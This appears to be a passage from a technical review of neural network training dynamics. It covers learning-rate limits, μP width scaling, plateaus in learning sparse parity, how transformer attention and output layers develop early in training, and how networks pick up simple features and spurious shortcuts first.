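Too large a learning rate makes training unstable, as the diagonal network shows. When the two factors of a coordinate are equal and the target is 1, the loss has curvature 2 at the solution, so gradient descent settles there only if η is below 1. At η = 1.2, the effective weight ends up jumping between about 0.53 and 1.30. This upper limit follows from direct calculation, whereas the lower limit in Frei and colleagues' theorem lets the proof skip the stage in which a neuron is only partly aligned.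 Nothing in the mechanism suggests that several smaller steps would fail.

In the two-patch model, training provably fails because noise grows when the signal-to-noise ratio is below Cao and colleagues' threshold. This happens even when the learning rate and initial weights meet every condition, so choosing them well cannot make up for a signal this weak.

Setting all the initial weights to exactly zero removes the network's initial advantage. The weights in Cao and colleagues' network would then never change, because the slope of zᑫ is zero at the origin. A batch that is too small can also hide the advantage. For online descent on a single hidden direction, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that too few examples leave the alignment near zero. For sparse parity, Kou and colleagues' total of d^(k−1) examples matches the order of a lower bound for algorithms that use only noisy averages of the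 data.

The constants in the proof may be stricter than training requires. With 1,000 examples instead of 250,000 in the parity example, about three quarters of the noise weights would get a wrong push on the first step. The signal gradient would still be more than three standard errors from zero, so the network might well learn, but the proof would no longer apply.

Glasgow's requirement of more than d examples in every batch also comes from the method of proof, which bounds the error at each step instead of letting errors cancel over time. She leaves open whether batches of one example would work. Her proof doesn't cover training on one fixed data set, because making the gradient accurate for all possible weights at once would take about d² examples. It also relies on training both layers together, so that a neuron with a strong signal gains a larger output weight, which speeds up its growth.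 With fixed output weights, neurons without a strong signal might grow just as fast, and she could not rule this out with her tools.

### A larger step that saves examples

A learning rate can also be too small to reveal the label's structure, as Tsiolis and colleagues showed for Gaussian inputs with one hidden direction. This effect does not occur in plain online descent, where the update contains the label only as y at any learning rate.

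It needs two steps on each example, as in the batch-reuse methods of the previous section. If the first has learning rate η, it changes w·x by about ηd·yσ′(w·x). The second gradient is therefore

y σ′(w·x + ηd·yσ′(w·x)) x

Expanding it in powers of ηd gives terms with y, ηd·y², (ηd)²·y³ and so on. For y = z³ − 3z, the information exponents of y, y² and y³ are 3, 2 and 1.

The extra terms help only if η is large enough. Multiplying a signal by a small factor ηd slows its growth by that factor, and the second step must also shrink by the same factor to keep the noise under control. The number of examples therefore rises by 1/(ηd)². For z³ − 3z the first term needs about d² examples and the second about d/(ηd)², so the second takes over when η exceeds d^(−3/2). For d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms:

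| Learning rate of the first step | Examples |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ or less | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ |

At the largest learning rate the theorem allows, 1/d, the generative exponent determines how many examples are needed. At larger rates, the higher powers of the label make the update too large for the theorem to apply. Reducing the number of examples also requires two gradients per example, separate learning rates for the two steps, and a decisive term with the right sign. A randomly chosen activation function gives that term the right sign with a probability that does not shrink as d grows.

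Tsiolis and colleagues also propose a version that updates a neuron's output weight first, then uses the new value to update its hidden weights on the same example. This brings in y² without a second step on the hidden weights. For z³ − 3z, the critical learning rate for the output weight is 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. In their simulation with one neuron and 50 inputs, the number of examples needed stayed flat until the learning rate η reached a critical value, then fell in proportion to 1/η², as predicted.

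The result may explain why the best known guarantees for full-batch gradient flow still depend on the information exponent, even though gradient flow reuses every example continuously. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, and in that limit the terms with higher powers of the label vanish.

### How practitioners scale with width

The theorems relate these settings to the number of inputs d or the number of samples n, but engineers who train large models more often ask how to change them when they make a network wider. Standard parameterisation, the usual practice, gives each weight an initial variance of one over the number of inputs to its layer and uses one learning rate for the whole network. The main alternative is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which Yang and Hu introduced so that hidden features would keep changing at any width.

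In μP, the output weights start with a variance of 1/p² instead of 1/p, where p is now the width of each hidden layer. With 10,000 neurons of typical activity 1, the initial output is then about 0.01 instead of about 1. This is the practical counterpart of the near-zero output in the proofs. For Adam, μP also divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by p. Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so if all p weight changes push a neuron's total input in the same direction, that input changes by about p times the learning rate. Dividing the learning rate by p keeps this change about the same at every width. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) restates this rule.

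Under μP, engineers can find a good learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof that this works, for deep linear networks trained by gradient descent. In the simplest case, with one training example whose squared length equals its dimension, the best learning rate for the first step approaches 1/L as the width grows, where L is the number of trained layers. With four trained layers, it is close to 0.25 at any large width. Under standard parameterisation, the best learning rate shrinks towards zero as the width grows.

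Standard parameterisation works better than this theory suggests. The theory predicts that learning rates proportional to 1/p lead to the kernel regime and that larger ones make the output blow up. But Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) observed in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that the best learning rate often falls only in proportion to 1/√p. When the width grows from 256 to 16,384 neurons, the best learning rate then falls by a factor of 8 instead of 64.

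They trace the difference to the loss. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√p, the output grows like √p after a step. Under squared loss, a larger output produces a larger gradient, and training diverges. Under cross-entropy, the extension of logistic loss to many classes, the factor corresponding to g(x) never exceeds 1, so training stays stable while the hidden layers learn features. Experiments with fully connected networks and with language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters supported the predicted limits for gradient descent. A network trained with cross-entropy at this learning rate almost immediately violates the proofs' condition that the output stay near zero. Feature learning therefore does not depend on that condition, though it makes growth easy to analyse.

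Researchers agree less about whether μP works for the reason its derivation gives. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly updates align with a layer's inputs during language model training. The alignment μP assumes was present only briefly at the start. After that, weight decay kept the rate of change similar across widths, provided engineers raised the decay coefficient as they lowered the learning rate. A longer warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a small value, could largely replace μP's scaling.

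Batch size affects how closely a weight update aligns with the inputs. With a batch of one, the update to a neuron's weights is a multiple of the input, so it aligns perfectly with that input. An update that sums m unrelated inputs in p dimensions has a typical alignment of √(1/m + 1/p) with each of them. If m is much smaller than p, the alignment is about 1/√m, which fits μP's assumption that alignment does not depend on the width p. If m is much larger than p, the alignment is about 1/√p, no better than that of a random vector. Language models are usually in the second case, because every token in a batch counts as an input.

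Haas and colleagues found that alignment hardly depended on width even after about 2,000 batches. This result and that of Kosson and colleagues can both hold, although they seem to conflict, because the two groups measured different things. Haas and colleagues measured the effect of the accumulated weight change, relative to the largest effect a change of that size could have on any input, while Kosson and colleagues measured individual updates with a different norm. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also reports that the benefit of μP appears mainly early in training and that longer runs need adjusted weight decay.

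In current practice, μP is one part of a longer procedure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, tuned the learning rate on a 0.6-billion-parameter language model and found that the best value stayed the same at two, four and eight times the width, but shifted without μP's learning-rate scaling. They then used short runs to estimate how the learning rate should change with the amount of data, and trained a 155-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Because published rules for batch size conflict, they chose the size that used their hardware most efficiently, about 32 million tokens, rather than deriving it from a signal gradient.

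## Do experiments and transformers show the same early growth?

Many of the proofs assume settings that practitioners would not choose, such as very large batches or a single very large step. Experiments with ordinary settings can show whether networks still amplify their signal weights gradually, and whether this explains the long plateaus in their loss curves. In 2022, Barak and colleagues ran an early large test, training about 100 million small networks on sparse parity.

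### Parity in fifteen kinds of network

In the main experiment, the inputs had 10, 20 or 30 entries, of which 2, 3 or 4 were hidden. Six of the fifteen configurations were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons and either ReLU or zᵏ as the activation function. Eight had a single neuron with an unusual activation function, such as a sine wave or a zigzag, which lets one neuron represent a whole parity. The last multiplied together k linear functions of the input.

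Barak and colleagues trained each configuration with SGD on fresh batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, using three kinds of random initial weights and three loss functions. A combination of settings passed if, for at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 trials reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. Every combination passed, although one could pass with 80% of its trials failing. Still, a network that had not found the hidden entries would get about half of the test inputs wrong, so even one successful trial is hard to attribute to luck.

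The majority calculation gives no signal for parities with odd k, but the networks could still learn them because their biases break the symmetry that makes the signal vanish. Without biases, some configurations failed when k was odd.

With 50 inputs and k = 3, a ReLU network with 100 neurons still found the hidden entries when 49% of the labels were flipped at random. It can't have found them by solving a system of equations, because that method fails when labels are noisy.

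On small inputs, the number of steps grew like a power of d, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. The exponent increased on larger inputs, at least with a constant learning rate, so timings on 30 inputs don't reliably predict timings on 1,000. Barak and colleagues suspect this happens because the weights drift from their initial values before the network has seen enough examples to identify the signal.

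### Random search or hidden progress?

The loss and accuracy barely change during most of a run, so SGD might be searching at random until it finds the right weights. A search through all sets of k entries would also take on the order of dᵏ steps, so the scaling of the step count alone cannot rule out random search.

The spread of the finishing times is better evidence. A random search has no memory, so its chance of success is the same at every step it reaches. It would finish in under a tenth of its median time in 6.7% of runs, or about 67,000 in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start.

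They also trained networks repeatedly from each set of initial weights, using different random batches. Finishing times were similar for runs with the same initial weights and varied much more between sets. If training were a random search driven by batch noise, the batches would matter more. The number of steps also levelled off even as the width rose to three million neurons, whereas in a random search a wide network would act like many searches in parallel and finish sooner in proportion to its width.

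Barak and colleagues found that the weights make progress during the plateau. The largest change in any weight since initialisation rose steadily while the loss stayed flat, in a pattern that random fluctuations alone would not produce. In their explanation, each weight takes a random walk, and the signal weights also have a small, consistent drift. After t steps, the drift has moved a signal weight a distance proportional to t, while random fluctuations have moved every weight a distance proportional to √t.

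Suppose a weight drifts by 0.01 units per step and also moves randomly by about 1 unit per step. After 100 steps, the drift adds up to 1 unit and the random fluctuations to about 10, so the drift is too small to see. After 10,000 steps, both are about 100. After 100,000 steps, the drift is 1,000 and the fluctuations are about 316. In the plots of individual weights, the loss began to fall only once the signal weights had outgrown all the noise weights.

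This measurement is evidence against a search without memory, but Barak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not identify the cause of the drift. They also computed the Fourier gap for small cases with other initial weights and activation functions, and it was often comparable to the majority function's gap. For a sine neuron, the gap grew during training, which their theory does not explain.

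The error also doesn't always plateau before it falls. In networks with 1,000 neurons and the activation function zᵏ, it began to fall almost immediately when the batches were large, while ReLU networks kept their plateaus at every batch size. The activation function can therefore determine whether the same gradual progress is visible.

### A product network that can be solved exactly

To show why progress stays hidden for so long, Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the product network. It splits the input into k blocks of b entries, and the task places one hidden entry in each block. The network computes

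f(x) = (w₁·x₁)(w₂·x₂)…(wₖ·xₖ)

where xᵢ is the ith block and wᵢ its weight vector. The loss is −y f(x). The label y is the product of the k hidden entries, so a term in the gradient averages to zero unless every block contributes its own hidden entry. On average, the noise weights therefore never move. If vᵢ is the signal weight in block i, it grows at a rate equal to the product of the other signal weights. When all the weights start at 1, the signal weights stay equal and follow

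dv/dt = v^(k−1)

For k = 3, this is the equation du/dt = u² from the races between neurons, with v in place of u, and its solution is v = 1/(1 − t). The signal weight doubles from 1 to 2 by t = 1/2 and becomes infinite at t = 1.

Accuracy lags even further behind. In each block, the noise weights add a random contribution of typical size √b. If that contribution is larger than v, the block's sign is a coin toss, and so is the network's prediction. The prediction is reliable only if the noise is smaller than v in all k blocks at once. If this happens in one block with probability q, the accuracy is ½ + ½qᵏ. For three blocks of 10,000 entries, the noise has a typical size of 100, which gives:

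| Time | Signal weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.00% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.00% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.03% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 50.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 66% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 93% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 99.9% |

The network spends about 97% of its training time with an accuracy below 51%, although its signal weights grow throughout. With four blocks of the same size, this share is 99.96%. Barak and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 3, the share of training time left after the network first beats chance shrinks like b^(1−k/2), so the jump in accuracy looks more sudden for longer inputs. The theorem also covers random initial weights if the product of the initial signal weights is positive, which has probability 1/2.

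For k = 2, growth is only exponential and the plateau is much less extreme. With two blocks of 10,000 entries, accuracy reaches 51% at t = 2.9 and 99% at t = 5.5, so the network is near chance for about half of that time.

A second theorem covers SGD with batches as small as one example. It uses learning rates small enough that random fluctuations never move any weight by more than ½, and enough steps for the drift of the signal weights to add up. The guarantee is loose, requiring more than 17 million steps for 30 inputs and k = 3 even without its logarithmic factors, while the networks in the experiments needed fewer than 100,000. The simplified network also has an advantage over ordinary networks because it is built around the fact that each block contains exactly one hidden entry.

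### Making every direction move at the same speed

If plateaus occur because the weights move slowly along useful directions, speeding up that movement should shorten the plateaus. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) tested a method that does this in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*. The gradient of a hidden layer is a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights furthest along the modes of this matrix with the largest singular values. Egalitarian gradient descent keeps the direction of every mode but sets all the nonzero singular values to 1. If a gradient has singular values of 1 and 0.01, an ordinary step moves the weights 100 times as far along the first mode as along the second, while an egalitarian step moves them equally far along both.

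On sparse parity, with two-layer ReLU networks and batches of 32 examples, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% test accuracy fell sharply:

| Inputs | Hidden entries | Ordinary SGD | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 7,873 | 109 |
| 100 | 3 | 1,784 | 115 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,273 | 254 |

The method needs 16 to 72 times fewer epochs, but each step takes longer because it has to decompose a matrix. Overall, training time was 2.5 to 14.5 times shorter.

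This supports the view that the gradient already contains useful information during the plateau, and that ordinary training uses it too slowly. But it does not show that unequal speeds are the whole cause, because the method also changes the length of each step. A matrix with r singular values equal to 1 has length √r. With 32 examples per batch, the length of an egalitarian step can therefore be up to √32, or about 5.7, times the learning rate, however small the original gradient was. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob observed that the method makes a large initial jump and moves little afterwards. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer steps early in training, when ordinary gradients are small.

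A simpler version divides each column of the gradient by its length, so the weights attached to each input together take a step of fixed length, whether or not the label depends on that input. This version reached 95% in 520 epochs for k = 2 and in 120 for k = 3, but never for k = 4. Where it works, longer steps cannot explain why the weights on the signal inputs grow more. A plausible explanation is that their steps keep pointing the same way while the steps of the other weights partly cancel, as in the random walks with drift.

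The theory behind the method covers a much simpler case, a linear classifier with two features. The label depends only on the first feature, and the second has a small variance ε. A large initial weight on the second feature spoils predictions on the test data until it decays. Ordinary gradient descent shrinks this weight by a fraction ηε per step, so with η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 it takes about 690 steps to halve. When both directions move at the same speed, the weight halves in about 7 steps.

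The delay in the linear model comes from a noise weight that shrinks slowly, not from signal weights that grow slowly, as in the product network. The parity inputs also all have the same variance, so the reason for the slow decay in the linear model does not directly apply to them. The intervention shortens the plateau on parity, but the theory does not yet explain why.

Besides parity, the method also sped up learning of multiplication modulo 97, where it reduced the steps a two-layer transformer needed to reach 95% accuracy from 55,780 to 1,170. Training was unstable until Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob switched to an approximate decomposition, with which the transformer needed 980 steps. Muon, an optimiser that engineers use to train large language models, applies a similar operation to a running average of the gradients.

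### When one layer has to wait for another

In a deeper network, a layer may get no useful gradient until a later layer can use its output. Barak and colleagues built an example with the activation function z², in which the label is the product of four input entries. If the first hidden layer trains alone, with a fixed linear combination of its neurons as the output, each term in its gradient multiplies the label by at most two input entries, so the average gradient is exactly zero. Adding a second hidden layer, which squares combinations of the first layer's outputs, introduces terms with four entries and gives the first layer a signal.

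Networks with only two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second learned the task when their layers were trained together. They succeeded within 20,000 steps in all ten runs of each setting, with 10 to 30 inputs and up to four hidden entries. Proofs that analyze training one layer at a time would not cover this result.

### Word statistics in a transformer's first steps

Transformers, the networks behind language models, show a similar dependence between layers. They process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention layer updates the vector representing each token by adding a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. The weights depend on the tokens, so training can change which parts of the text the model uses.

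Barak and colleagues included a one-layer transformer in their parity experiments. It learned the same small parities only with the Adam optimiser and batches of at least 16 examples. With ordinary SGD, it learned only a few of the smallest parities.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first steps of training on natural text. Its theorem covers transformers with several attention layers but without the feedforward layers that language models normally contain. The weights start at zero or very close to it. The three most important kinds of matrix are the attention matrix, which determines how strongly one token attends to another; the value matrix, which transforms the information that attention collects; and the output matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

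At zero weights, the model gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, 1/V. The gradient of the output matrix is the difference between what follows each token in the data and this uniform guess. For tokens i and j, the first step therefore adds η times

(frequency of i followed by j) − (frequency of i)/V

Suppose that "red" makes up 0.1% of the text, "ball" follows it 10% of the time, and the vocabulary has 3,000 words. This difference is then about 0.0001 for "ball" and slightly negative for any word that never follows "red".

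The value matrix affects the prediction only through the output matrix, which is zero at first, so it cannot change until the second step. The attention matrix works through both of the others and cannot change until the third. From zero weights, the order is therefore fixed by the structure of the network. After s steps, the leading terms are known statistics of the text multiplied by these coefficients:

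| Matrix | First change | Coefficient | After 5 steps at η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | step 1 | sη | 0.025 |
| Value | step 2 | s(s − 1)η²/2 | 0.00025 |
| Attention | step 3 | about s⁴η⁴/8 for large s | 0.00000002 |

The output matrix records which word tends to follow which. The value matrix combines this information with a record of which words tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text, such as "pond" and "lake" before "fish". The attention matrix records how much one word helps to predict what comes after another. It does this partly by treating words as interchangeable if the same words tend to precede them, as with "she" and "they". Every layer starts with the same leading terms.

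This differs from the amplification of a small random advantage, because the statistics of the text determine the first updates and no neuron has to outgrow the others. But growth depends on earlier growth in a similar way, because the matrices after each matrix limit how fast it can change.

With three layers, 200-token sequences and a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem covers only the first five training steps. Its error bound is loosest for the attention matrix, where it grows with sequence length. Measurements on trained models are therefore better evidence than the theorem alone of how far the description holds.

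Im and colleagues trained a three-layer network of this kind on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with the vocabulary cut to 3,000 words. At a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine between the predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for all three kinds of matrix over 100 epochs. At 0.05, the weights moved much further, but the cosine was still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the loss from guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, so the formulas remained informative well after the model had begun to learn.

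Im and colleagues also tested Pythia-1.4B, the only realistic language model tested here. It has 1.4 billion parameters, and its developers published its weights at many points during training. Pythia has feedforward layers and many attention heads, which are separate attention computations within a layer. Its matrices therefore do not correspond one to one with those in the theorem, so the researchers compared patterns of correlation between tokens instead. Early in training, these agreed strongly with the predicted patterns in every layer, except for the attention weights of the first layer. The agreement then weakened, starting in the earlier layers, and individual heads began to specialise, starting in the middle of the network.

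Matching correlation patterns are weaker evidence than matching weights. They show that Pythia learned similar word associations early on, but not that its weights followed the formulas step by step. Im and colleagues also note that these features change the model's text output only slightly.

### Attention that lags behind the output layer

A proof by Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, shows how attention can find the relevant positions once the output layer has made a start. Their model has one layer and one attention head. It reads a string of symbols from an alphabet of size d and has to decide whether the string contains one particular symbol, which it does not know in advance. The strings can have any length, and half of them contain the target symbol. The network computes

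f = β₁γ₁ + β₂γ₂ + … + β_dγ_d − 1

where γᵢ is the share of attention that goes to symbol i, and βᵢ is that symbol's output weight. The label is +1 or −1. Each symbol has an attention score αᵢ, and a higher score gives it a larger share.

Both layers have to learn. Suppose the target's output weight has its ideal value of 2 and the other output weights are zero. If attention is spread evenly and the target appears once in a string of 50 symbols, it gets 2% of the attention, and the output is −0.96, which has the wrong sign. If the target's attention score instead exceeds the others by 10, its share rises to 99.8% and the output to almost +1.

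Raising αᵢ changes the output by γᵢ(βᵢ − β̄), where β̄ is the attention-weighted average of the output weights. If all the output weights are equal, this change is zero for every symbol, so the attention scores cannot move until a gradient step makes the output weights unequal.

If all weights start at zero and d = 50, the output is initially −1 for every string. This is already correct for strings without the target, so only strings containing the target contribute to the gradient. Averaged over all strings, each symbol has a share of 2%. All of the target's share comes from strings that contribute to the gradient, compared with just under half for any other symbol. After one step, the target therefore has about twice the output weight of every other symbol.

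The next step updates the attention scores. Strings without the target don't change the scores, because all their symbols have equal output weights. In strings with the target, the output is too low and the target's output weight is above average, so the step raises the target's attention score and lowers the others. This shifts attention toward the positions that hold the target.

Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that the model learns the task for every possible target after one output step, one attention step and further training of the output layer. With finite data, this takes on the order of d log d examples. The attention step must be very large. For d = 50, an output learning rate of 20 and a target loss of 0.01, the theorem requires an attention learning rate of more than 25,000.

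They also prove that if attention starts out evenly spread, taking the attention step first fails for at least one target, no matter how the output layer is trained afterwards. The same is true of training either layer alone. So the usual recipe for two-layer networks, which is to find the features with one gradient step and then train the output layer on them, does not carry over to this transformer.

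When both layers trained together, as in practice, the output weights separated first. In one run with 50 symbols, attention began to move noticeably at step 31 and had almost settled on the target by step 127. Han and Ghoshdastidar cite earlier experiments with a similar delay, in which models learned which token usually follows a given token before they learned to look up what had followed that token earlier in the same text.

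They compared the training orders on six tasks. These are the average test accuracies for three of them, from random initial weights:

| Training order | Contains one hidden symbol | Contains both of two hidden symbols | Predicts from earlier pairs in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Attention only | 50% | 94% | 2% |
| Output only | 86% | 75% | 16% |
| Attention, then output | 76% | 91% | 26% |
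| Output, attention, output | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Training the output layer both before and after attention matched joint training on five of the six tasks. The exception was the task with two hidden symbols, where training attention alone worked about as well. The model for that task had four heads, because one head cannot represent it. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with four sets of random output weights, some heads already favour one of the hidden symbols, so their attention gets a useful gradient from the start. Language models have many heads in each layer, so the proof that attention-first training fails may not apply to them. It is not yet known how many heads are enough to make the initial output step unnecessary.

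## What do these results explain about the features networks learn?

The proofs suggest that a network first learns directions whose correlation with the label is already detectable by its random initial neurons, starting with those that grow fastest. Early updates do not reflect how well a direction would predict the label once the network had learned to use it fully, so the first features need not be the most predictive. If this account is right, networks should learn simple functions first, depend heavily on the structure of their inputs, and sometimes learn a misleading feature before a reliable one.

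### Linear functions first

A linear correlation is the easiest kind to detect. In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that early in training, a two-layer network makes almost the same predictions as a linear model. The theorem covers ReLU and other common activation functions, and any bounded labels. It assumes that training reuses the same examples at every step, and that the inputs have mean zero, no direction of very large variance, and coordinates that are independent after a linear change of variables. The numbers of examples and neurons must both exceed the input dimension d by a factor of a small power of d, or by more in some cases when the output layer is trained.

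If only the hidden layer trains, the matching model is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If the output layer trains too, the model also needs the length of the input as a feature. The match lasts for d·log(d)/η steps, up to a constant factor. If the inputs vary by a comparable amount in every direction, this is long enough for the linear model to reach its best fit.

In the proof, the network stays near the kernel regime during this phase. The kernel is a nonlinear function of two inputs' dot product divided by d. For different random inputs this ratio is only about 1/√d, and the function is nearly linear over that range, which gives a linear model. Networks can therefore learn simple functions first without any neuron amplifying a signal. The theorem is also consistent with the plateau on XOR, where the best linear model outputs zero.

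In a test with 50 inputs and 20,000 examples, a network of 256 neurons and its linear model had indistinguishable losses for 1,000 steps. The network kept improving after that. Networks with four hidden layers, trained to tell cats from horses in shrunken CIFAR-10 images, also matched a linear model for about 1,000 steps.

Later experiments extended the sequence beyond linear functions. The review *Position* (2026) describes networks that first use differences between class averages, then covariances, and only later higher-order statistics. Across model sizes and architectures, language models' predictions first match the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of triples. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) cautions that, in a simple model of this sequence, a single neuron uses more complex statistics while its boundary remains a straight line. The neuron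 first separates the class averages with the line, then rotates it to allow for covariance.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that "simple" has several distinct meanings. A function may be simple because it varies slowly, or because a ReLU network represents it with few linear pieces. *Position* raises the possibility that networks actually favour patterns that are common in their data, and that these happen to be simple.

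Growth rate is a more precise guide than simplicity to which features a network learns first, and it depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent on two-layer linear networks with spectral descent, an idealised form of Muon that moves all singular directions at the same speed. A direction with target strength s is the product of two factors, and each factor must reach √s. At equal speeds, weaker directions therefore finish first, at time 0.5 for a strength of 0.25 and time 1 for a strength of 1. Under gradient descent, with both products starting at 0.000001, the stronger direction reaches half its target at time 6.9 and the weaker one at 24.9. The usual order from strong to weak therefore depends on gradient descent as much as on the data.

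### What the inputs contribute

In the dictionary model of Shi and colleagues, each input is a sum of patterns from a fixed list, just as an image might contain lines and rectangles. The label depends only on how many of the k relevant patterns are present. Every relevant pattern has the same positive correlation with the label, and each background pattern appears independently of all the others.

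These conditions allow even a parity label. For example, the label could be +1 when an odd number of three relevant patterns are present. If each pattern appears independently in half of the inputs, no single pattern correlates with the label. But if half of the data is replaced with inputs that contain either all three patterns or none, any one pattern determines the label among those inputs, so the first gradient step has a component along all three.

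The first gradient step also leaves small errors along the background patterns, which together can obscure the signal. A second step makes these errors much smaller relative to the signal. In a simulation with 100 patterns, five of them relevant, and parity labels, a classifier trained on the neurons' outputs was about 52% accurate after one step and about 100% accurate after two. Kernel and random-feature models did much worse than the trained network.

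Shi and colleagues also proved a limit for any linear model on N features fixed before it sees the data. On some task of this kind, its loss is at least

p(1 − B√(2N)/2ᵏ)

where p is the probability of each background pattern and B caps the length of the model's weight vector. With k = 31 and B = 100, halving this bound takes about 6 × 10¹³ features. The trained network avoids the limit because the data tell it which patterns to combine.

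If each of 100 patterns instead appears independently with probability ½ and the labels are parities with k = 20, an algorithm that relies on noisy averages can do noticeably better than chance only if it uses about four million averages or if the averages are accurate to about one part in four million.

The correlation is an assumption of the model, so the theorem can't show that natural data have it. Shi and colleagues tested how inputs affect learning by mixing real images with Gaussian noise, labelling both with one trained network, and training a second network on the mixture. With CIFAR-10, the second network learned the real images about as well as when it was trained on the original data, but it learned the noise inputs more slowly and less accurately. The effect was weaker for handwritten digits.

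### A shortcut that grows first

A shortcut is a feature, such as grass in pictures of cows, that correlates with the label in the training data even though the label does not depend on it. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar add a shortcut to the XOR task. The first two coordinates determine the label, and a third equals the label except on a fraction λ of the examples. They train both layers of the network together on fresh batches.

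The third coordinate correlates with the label on its own, so its weight gets a push proportional to the size of the neuron's output weight. The push on the XOR weights depends on their tiny initial alignment and is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. With d = 10,000, the push on this shortcut coordinate's weight is roughly 100 times larger. Both sets of weights then grow exponentially from these unequal starts.

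The shortcut then slows the growth of the XOR weights, because examples that the network already classifies correctly contribute little to the gradient. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, if λ is well below 1/log(d), accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even with enough training examples to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) calculates the slowdown assuming that one part of the network has fully learned the shortcut and the rest still outputs almost nothing. The best output based on the shortcut alone has size log((1 − λ)/λ). At that output, g(x) equals λ where the shortcut is right and 1 − λ where it is wrong, which averages to 2λ(1 − λ). The average was ½ at the start, so the gradient on the useful feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) times its former size. This factor is 0.36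 for a shortcut that is wrong on 10% of examples and 0.04 for one that is wrong on 1%.

The majority calculation for parities also predicts which feature appears first. In one case, each input has 101 entries, the label is the product of four of them, and a shortcut, the product of two others, is wrong on 10% of examples. The initial gradient is about 80 times as large on the shortcut's entries as on the label's entries.

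In both examples the label is a perfect function of the useful feature, and the shortcut still grows first. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for the early linear phase. If the shortcut is much less noisy relative to its size than the useful feature, the network's output depends almost entirely on the shortcut, even though the useful feature predicts the class better. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) finds the same order in a two-layer convolutional network, where the projection onto the useful feature stays near its random initial size while the projection onto the shortcut grows.

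### When the useful feature catches up

A network can still learn a useful feature that grows more slowly than a shortcut. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a network with 100 neurons and a steady supply of fresh examples eventually learned the useful feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. The delay in learning the useful feature hardly changed until the shortcut's reliability passed a threshold, and then rose steeply.

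LaBonte and Muthukumar give a simplified one-neuron model of this recovery. If λ stays constant as d grows, the shortcut's weight levels off when the output reaches log((1 − λ)/λ). The XOR weight keeps growing at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ). If it is 0.001 when the shortcut levels off, the model gives these times, measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate:

| Shortcut wrong on | Growth rate of XOR weight | Time until XOR weight overtakes |
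|---|---|---|
| 10% of examples | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

Their simulations of full networks, with 100 inputs and 10 neurons, behaved similarly. When λ was large enough, several neurons picked up the XOR signal around step 500.

The shortcut usually remains in the network afterwards. Qiu and colleagues saw it fade only when it was a weak predictor, correct about 60% of the time. In both sets of experiments, separate groups of neurons came to represent the shortcut and the useful feature. This separation helps explain why a common repair works. Retraining only the output layer, on data where the shortcut is correct half the time, reduces the weight on the shortcut neurons.

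A network can also learn both features at once. Qiu and colleagues used staircase functions of 7 coordinates for the shortcut and 14 for the label, and the network learned parts of each from the start. Some methods for removing shortcuts assume this does not happen. They stop a first training run early and use its behaviour to pick the examples on which the shortcut fails. On the staircase data and a difficult image task, the overlap between the examples they picked and the correct ones stayed below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

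Image experiments also show the delay. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a network trained on coloured handwritten digits learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found that networks also moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grew. More data did not always help, because some of the complex features were unreliable too.

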